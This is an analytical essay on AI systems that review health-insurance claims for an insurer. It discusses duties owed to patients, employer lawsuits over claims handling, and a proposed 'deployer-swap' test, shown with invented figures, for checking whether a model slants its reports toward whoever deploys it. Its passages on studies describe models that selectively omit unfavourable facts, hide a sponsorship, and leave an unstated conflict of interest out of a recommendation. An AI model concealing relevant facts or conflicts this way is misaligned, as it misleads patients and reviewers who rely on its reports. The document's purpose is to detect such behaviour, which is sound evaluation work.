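Neutrality seems the obvious choice for a reviewer, and it deals with the problem of shared money because the contract already determines what members have agreed to pay for. But it is hard to know what a neutral answer would be, because medical necessity is a vague standard and past decisions are a poor guide to it. In the *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, Gartner chose not to train a model to judge whether a denial should be reversed, because historical outcomes contain biases he could not correct. He also warned that companies could repurpose his prediction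 models as semi-automated appeal reviewers.

A neutral system must also decide how far to look for evidence. If it reads only what the hospital attached, it will judge the woman's request fairly, but on the wrong evidence. If the plan's criteria are too strict, it will still apply them as written.

Under the fourth specification, the system works for the insurer, but the patient has four protections that the insurer can't switch off. The system must not deceive her or the reviewer, and it must not hide grounds for approval. It must also disclose whom it serves and tell her about her right to appeal. Similarly, American prosecutors represent the government but must hand over evidence that favours the defendant.

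An insurer could fulfil all of these modest duties and still refuse too much care. Disclosure may achieve little, because general conflict warnings did not eliminate the bias in the bonus experiment and most patients never appeal. The ban on hiding grounds for approval would probably do the most good, because it shows the therapist's note to the person who decides. To keep it manageable, the ban could cover only evidence relevant to the plan's published criteria.

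An insurer has little reason to adopt these duties if its competitors don't. Regulators could require them, or AI developers could add them to the rules that deployers can't override.

For software that an insurer deploys, the fourth specification is the most defensible. It lets the insurer refuse care that members shouldn't have to pay for, but not by hiding a patient's best evidence. It works best when the recommendation itself comes from a neutral reading of the contract, because reporting both notes helps nobody if the system then ignores one.

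### When employers complain about approvals

A claims system can fail the people it covers by improperly approving claims as well as by refusing them. In October 2026 six large employers sued UnitedHealth: Kraft Heinz, Whirlpool, Ralph Lauren, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers (Goforth, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, others sue UnitedHealth for alleged improper handling of claims*). *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that the employers, which have self-funded plans, allege that UnitedHealth improperly approved claims and took undisclosed fees. The patients in the Lokken suit accuse the same company of wrongly refusing care. Both accusations could be true, since they concern different plans and different people's money.

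Kraft Heinz made similar accusations against another administrator, Aetna, in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Kraft Panel Sues Aetna for Health Plan Missteps, Claims Data* (2023) reports an allegation that Aetna paid false and improper claims, including thousands of duplicates, through an automatic process with no human review. According to JD Supra's *Kraft Heinz Sues Aetna*, the company also alleged that Aetna checked claims less rigorously for self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims, than for fully insured ones, where Aetna pays them.

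These suits show why the deployer is not always the payer. When an administrator's software reviews a worker's claim, the administrator sets the software's instructions, but the employer pays the bill. Software that followed those instructions might approve too many claims or deny too many, depending on how the administrator earns its fees.

They also show that patient alignment doesn't mean approving every claim. Paying a duplicate bill gives the patient no extra care. Georgetown Law's *Wesco Inc. et al v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan*, which describes a similar dispute, notes that mismanaged plan money can raise premiums and drug costs and hold down wages. If a plan that spends $100 million a year on 10,000 workers lost 1% to improper claims, it would lose $1 million a year, or $100 per worker. A patient-aligned system should catch those claims, but it shouldn't make up the loss by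 refusing rehabilitation that someone needs.

### What the patient wants and what would help her

The woman may prefer to be at home with her cat rather than in a nursing facility, even if that makes another fall more likely. The AI could serve her interests by arguing for the facility, or respect her wishes by helping her go home.

Yu and colleagues discuss ways to measure how much a patient values an outcome. In a time trade-off, the patient says how many years in good health would be worth as much to her as a longer period in worse health. If eight years of walking freely would be worth as much to her as ten years with a walking frame, she values each year with the frame at 0.8 of a year without it. Doctors seldom have time to ask such questions, so researchers often use survey averages, which may not match her preferences. An AI system could ask her about them directly.

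The system might still not use her answer properly. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) examines this by varying patients' stated values and measuring how much a model's recommendation changes. Some change is desirable, because a system that gave everyone the same advice would be ignoring what patients care about.

Patients' emotions can affect the advice in a less useful way. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three models on 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery that may burst. The most common recommendation under every framing was not to treat. But Claude's answer was noncommittal in 13 cases when the patient spoke in the first person and was anxious about treatment, and in none when the researchers described the patient in the third person. A frightened patient may need to discuss the options, but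 she probably also needs a recommendation.

A patient's preference can also rest on a mistake. If the woman refuses the facility because she believes she will never be allowed to leave, the system should correct that belief before it acts on her wish. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that patients given a chatbot before outpatient visits reported following their doctors' recommendations less often. That is good if the chatbot helped them recognise poor advice and bad if it talked them out of sound treatment.

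The safest rule for an insurer's software is to report what the patient said without guessing what she meant. A patient who says she misses her home hasn't asked to go there, and the insurer shouldn't treat her remark as a reason to refuse to cover the facility.

### Changing only the deployer

Yu and colleagues draw on medical decision analysis, which separates the probability of an outcome from how much someone values it. This separation suggests how to test for patient alignment, because people with different interests may reasonably disagree about what an outcome is worth but should start from the same probabilities.

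For example, the woman might have a 70% chance of walking unaided after a stay in the facility and a 55% chance if she goes home, and the facility might cost $12,000 more. Each additional recovery would then cost $80,000 ($12,000 ÷ 0.15). She might think this is worth it, while a payer that is allowed to consider price might not. But if the payer's software estimated her chance after a facility stay at 60%, each additional recovery would appear to cost $240,000, and refusing to cover the stay would look reasonable even to people who share her values.

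In a deployer-swap test, the same AI system reviews the same files, and only the deployer named in its instructions changes. Independent clinicians first decide which requests meet the coverage criteria and list the important facts in each file. Scorers then check whether each answer states those facts correctly, and separately record whether it recommends approval.

In this invented example, researchers use 200 rehabilitation requests, of which 130 meet the criteria. Each file has ten important facts, five that support approval and five that count against it. The system answers every request five times for a hospital and five times for an insurer, which makes 1,000 answers for each deployer.

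| | Working for the hospital | Working for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval recommended, request meets criteria | 624 of 650 (96%) | 559 of 650 (86%) |
| Approval recommended, request doesn't | 96 of 350 (27%) | 51 of 350 (15%) |
| Facts stated wrongly | 100 of 10,000 (1.0%) | 110 of 10,000 (1.1%) |
| Supporting facts left out | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 550 of 5,000 (11%) |
| Opposing facts left out | 600 of 5,000 (12%) | 250 of 5,000 (5%) |

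Overall, the system recommends approval in 72% of its answers for the hospital and 61% for the insurer. With 200 files, the margin of error on that 11-point difference would be about four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The system hardly ever lies for either deployer, but it leaves out facts that don't suit the deployer, which a test for false statements alone would have missed. The insurer's version recommends refusing 91 valid requests, compared with 26 for the hospital's version. However, the hospital's version wrongly recommends approving 96 requests, compared with 51 for the insurer's. Giving every patient the hospital's version would protect more of those who need care, at the other members' expense.

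Each specification predicts a different result.

| Specification | Do the stated facts change with the deployer? | Does the recommendation change? |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the deployer within the law | They may, where the law allows omissions | It may |
| Advocate for this patient | No, though opposing facts may always be missing | No |
| Apply the contract neutrally | No | No |
| Obey the deployer, with duties to the patient | No | It may, for reasons the system states |

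The invented system reports different facts depending on who deploys it, so it fails the two stricter standards for an insurer's software, neutrality and obedience with duties. An advocate could pass the swap test and still mislead every reviewer in the same direction, so researchers should publish the error rates as well as the differences between them.

The questions are repeated because a model can give conflicting answers to the same question. Kohane found that GPT-4 sometimes contradicted its earlier choice when he asked again which of two patients to see first. For a similar purpose, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put each of their cases to every model in five separate sessions in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*. If two answers for the same deployer conflict 8% of the time, and answers for different deployers conflict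 17% of the time, nearly half of the apparent disagreement between deployers is ordinary inconsistency.

In a deployer-swap test, scorers should see only what the reviewer or patient would see, with the deployer's name removed. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the advertising experiment, their scoring model had access to the tested models' private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring". It therefore counted the sponsorship as disclosed and measured a concealment rate of 3%, compared with roughly 96% in the original study.

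A model's private reasoning is still worth checking separately. In one run of the bonus experiment, a model calculated that a cut would earn the chief executive the bonus and noted that this should not drive the decision. It then recommended the cut to the chief executive without mentioning either point. This omission doesn't prove that the bonus caused the recommendation, but an insurer that finds a similar omission in a patient's case should investigate it.

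Researchers could also vary the strength of the deployer's interest by first naming the insurer, then adding a general instruction to control costs, and finally telling the system that its deployer earns money only from refusals, as the companies in Medicare's WISeR programme do. A system whose advice stayed the same at the first step but changed at the last would be safe in some deployments and not in others. Another version, suggested by the allegation against Aetna, would keep the same insurer and change only whether the money comes from its own funds or an employer's.

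The test has to cover the insurer's whole system, not just the language model inside it. If an insurer has trained its software on years of wrongful denials, or set the threshold for automatic approval too high, the recommendations will be equally harsh whichever deployer is named in the prompt. Only comparing them with independent clinicians' decisions would reveal the problem.
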